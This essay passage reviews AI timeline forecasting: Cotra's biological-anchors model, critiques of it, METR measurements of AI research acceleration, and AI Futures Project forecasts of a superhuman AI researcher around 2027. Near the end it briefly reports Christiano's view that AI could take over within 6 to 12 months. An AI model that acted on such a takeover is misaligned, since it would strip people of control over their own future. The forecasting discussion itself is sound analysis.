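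Yudkowsky's defenders could say that nobody has tested his prediction exactly, because developers changed the data and methods as well as adding compute. For a time, larger training runs also seemed to help less. In August 2025, *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, 2025) reported that several runs much bigger than GPT-4's had brought no very large jumps. But the same post noted faster progress on METR's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured in human working time, that a model completes in half of its attempts. The time horizon was doubling about every 135 days in 2025, compared with 185 days in 2024.

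Alexander sees one real departure from the old trends since Cotra wrote, the arrival in 2024 of models that reason at length before they answer. He doesn't think this is the new paradigm he thought Yudkowsky was predicting. Whether it is depends on what counts as a paradigm, but losses have kept falling steadily, which is hard to describe as a plateau.

None of this settles Yudkowsky's main claim, that forecasters can learn almost nothing from the brain's computation. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, recalled in the same discussion that he had put his own values into Cotra's spreadsheet and got a median of about 2030. He considers his later work a continuation of hers. A critic replied that if the method can give 2030 or 2050 equally well, forecasters should admit that the intuition comes first. Kokotajlo answered that, as he remembered it, working with the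 model had changed his intuitions.

That exchange supports Cotra's framework but not its biology. To use the spreadsheet, people had to state their assumptions about spending, prices and algorithms, and some of hers were very good. She predicted a billion-dollar training run by 2025, and Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's GPT-4.5 cost about $400 million. In 2022, forecasters chosen for their strong records expected the largest run of 2024 to cost $35 million, and the largest of 2050 only $300 million. But Cotra's spending prediction required no knowledge of neurons.

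### Cotra's later dates

Cotra moved her median to 2040 in 2022, before ChatGPT came out. She said thinking about the question and talking to people had influenced her more than events had. One reader of Alexander's retrospective suspected that social pressure had shaped both her original and revised dates, since her estimates moved in the same direction as opinion around her. Alexander doubted this because Cotra had so little research on algorithmic progress to choose from in 2020.

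By November 2026 she was arguing from a different kind of evidence, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. It found that Anthropic's models had improved about twice as fast over the past year as over the year before, and that AI was probably responsible for most of the current speed-up. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't fully check these findings.

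Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, worked out what this means for researchers. Better methods are only one source of progress, and growing compute is the other. To double the overall pace, methods have to improve two to three times as fast. Researchers also need compute for experiments, and she assumed that

rate of new methods ∝ √(research labour × experiment compute).

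With the same compute, making AI progress two to three times faster takes 4 to 9 times as much labour. Because ideas also get harder to find, she estimates that it takes about 10 times as much. Anthropic's staff estimate their own speed-up at about 12 times. Her "naive extrapolation" from there is superintelligence within a year, though she doesn't present that as her median. The calculation doesn't depend on any facts about the brain.

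### What forecasters use instead

The AI Futures Project has similarly stopped using the brain in its forecasts. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) used several methods to forecast when a "superhuman AI researcher" will arrive. They define this as AI so good that a company would rather rely on it alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. The forecasters all expect it in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down.

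| What they extrapolate | Date |
|---|---|
| AI's judgement about which research to pursue | July or September 2027 |
| How much faster staff say AI makes them | Mid-2028 |
| Share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI automates | Late 2027 |
| Research speed-up per point on Epoch AI's index of AI ability | July or December 2027 |
| Their full model, limited to runs that match METR's estimate | February 2027 |

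They also cite a simple model by Davidson, which points to 2027 as well. None of these methods bases its forecast on the brain, a human childhood or evolution.

The group's full model still has the structure of Cotra's, comparing the effective compute available with the effective compute required, but it gets the requirement from AI systems. At first it used METR's time horizon to estimate the compute needed for an "automated coder", an AI that a company would keep even if that meant firing all its human programmers. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead admit in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) that nobody knows what time horizon corresponds to an automated coder, or whether any finite one does. Cotra had a similar problem when she had to decide how many FLOP to equate with a brain.

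In August they added two alternatives, AI companies' revenue and how much AI speeds up programmers. They prefer the second. If AI makes programmers 1.5 times as fast, the gain is 0.5, and if it makes them twice as fast, the gain is 1. They measure how long this gain takes to double and extend the trend until it reaches the level they expect of an automated coder.

Forecasters could hardly have done this in 2020, when AI did too little useful research for anyone to measure a trend. Cotra turned to biology partly because she saw no good way to extrapolate from what AI could do. Now that trends can be measured, even people who worked on the biological estimates rely on other evidence. Paul Christiano's survey of natural and human designs had supported Cotra's figure for the size of a transformative model. He now thinks AI could take over within 6 to 12 months, according to Mowshowitz's *Quickly,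 There's No Time* (2026).

The new methods don't have much of a record yet either. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for the automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028 after only three months. When METR's assessment came out in November, Lifland and colleagues calculated that, because of AI, progress was 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise have been. Less than three months earlier, their model's most aggressive forecast had put the chance of this happening by then below 4 percent.
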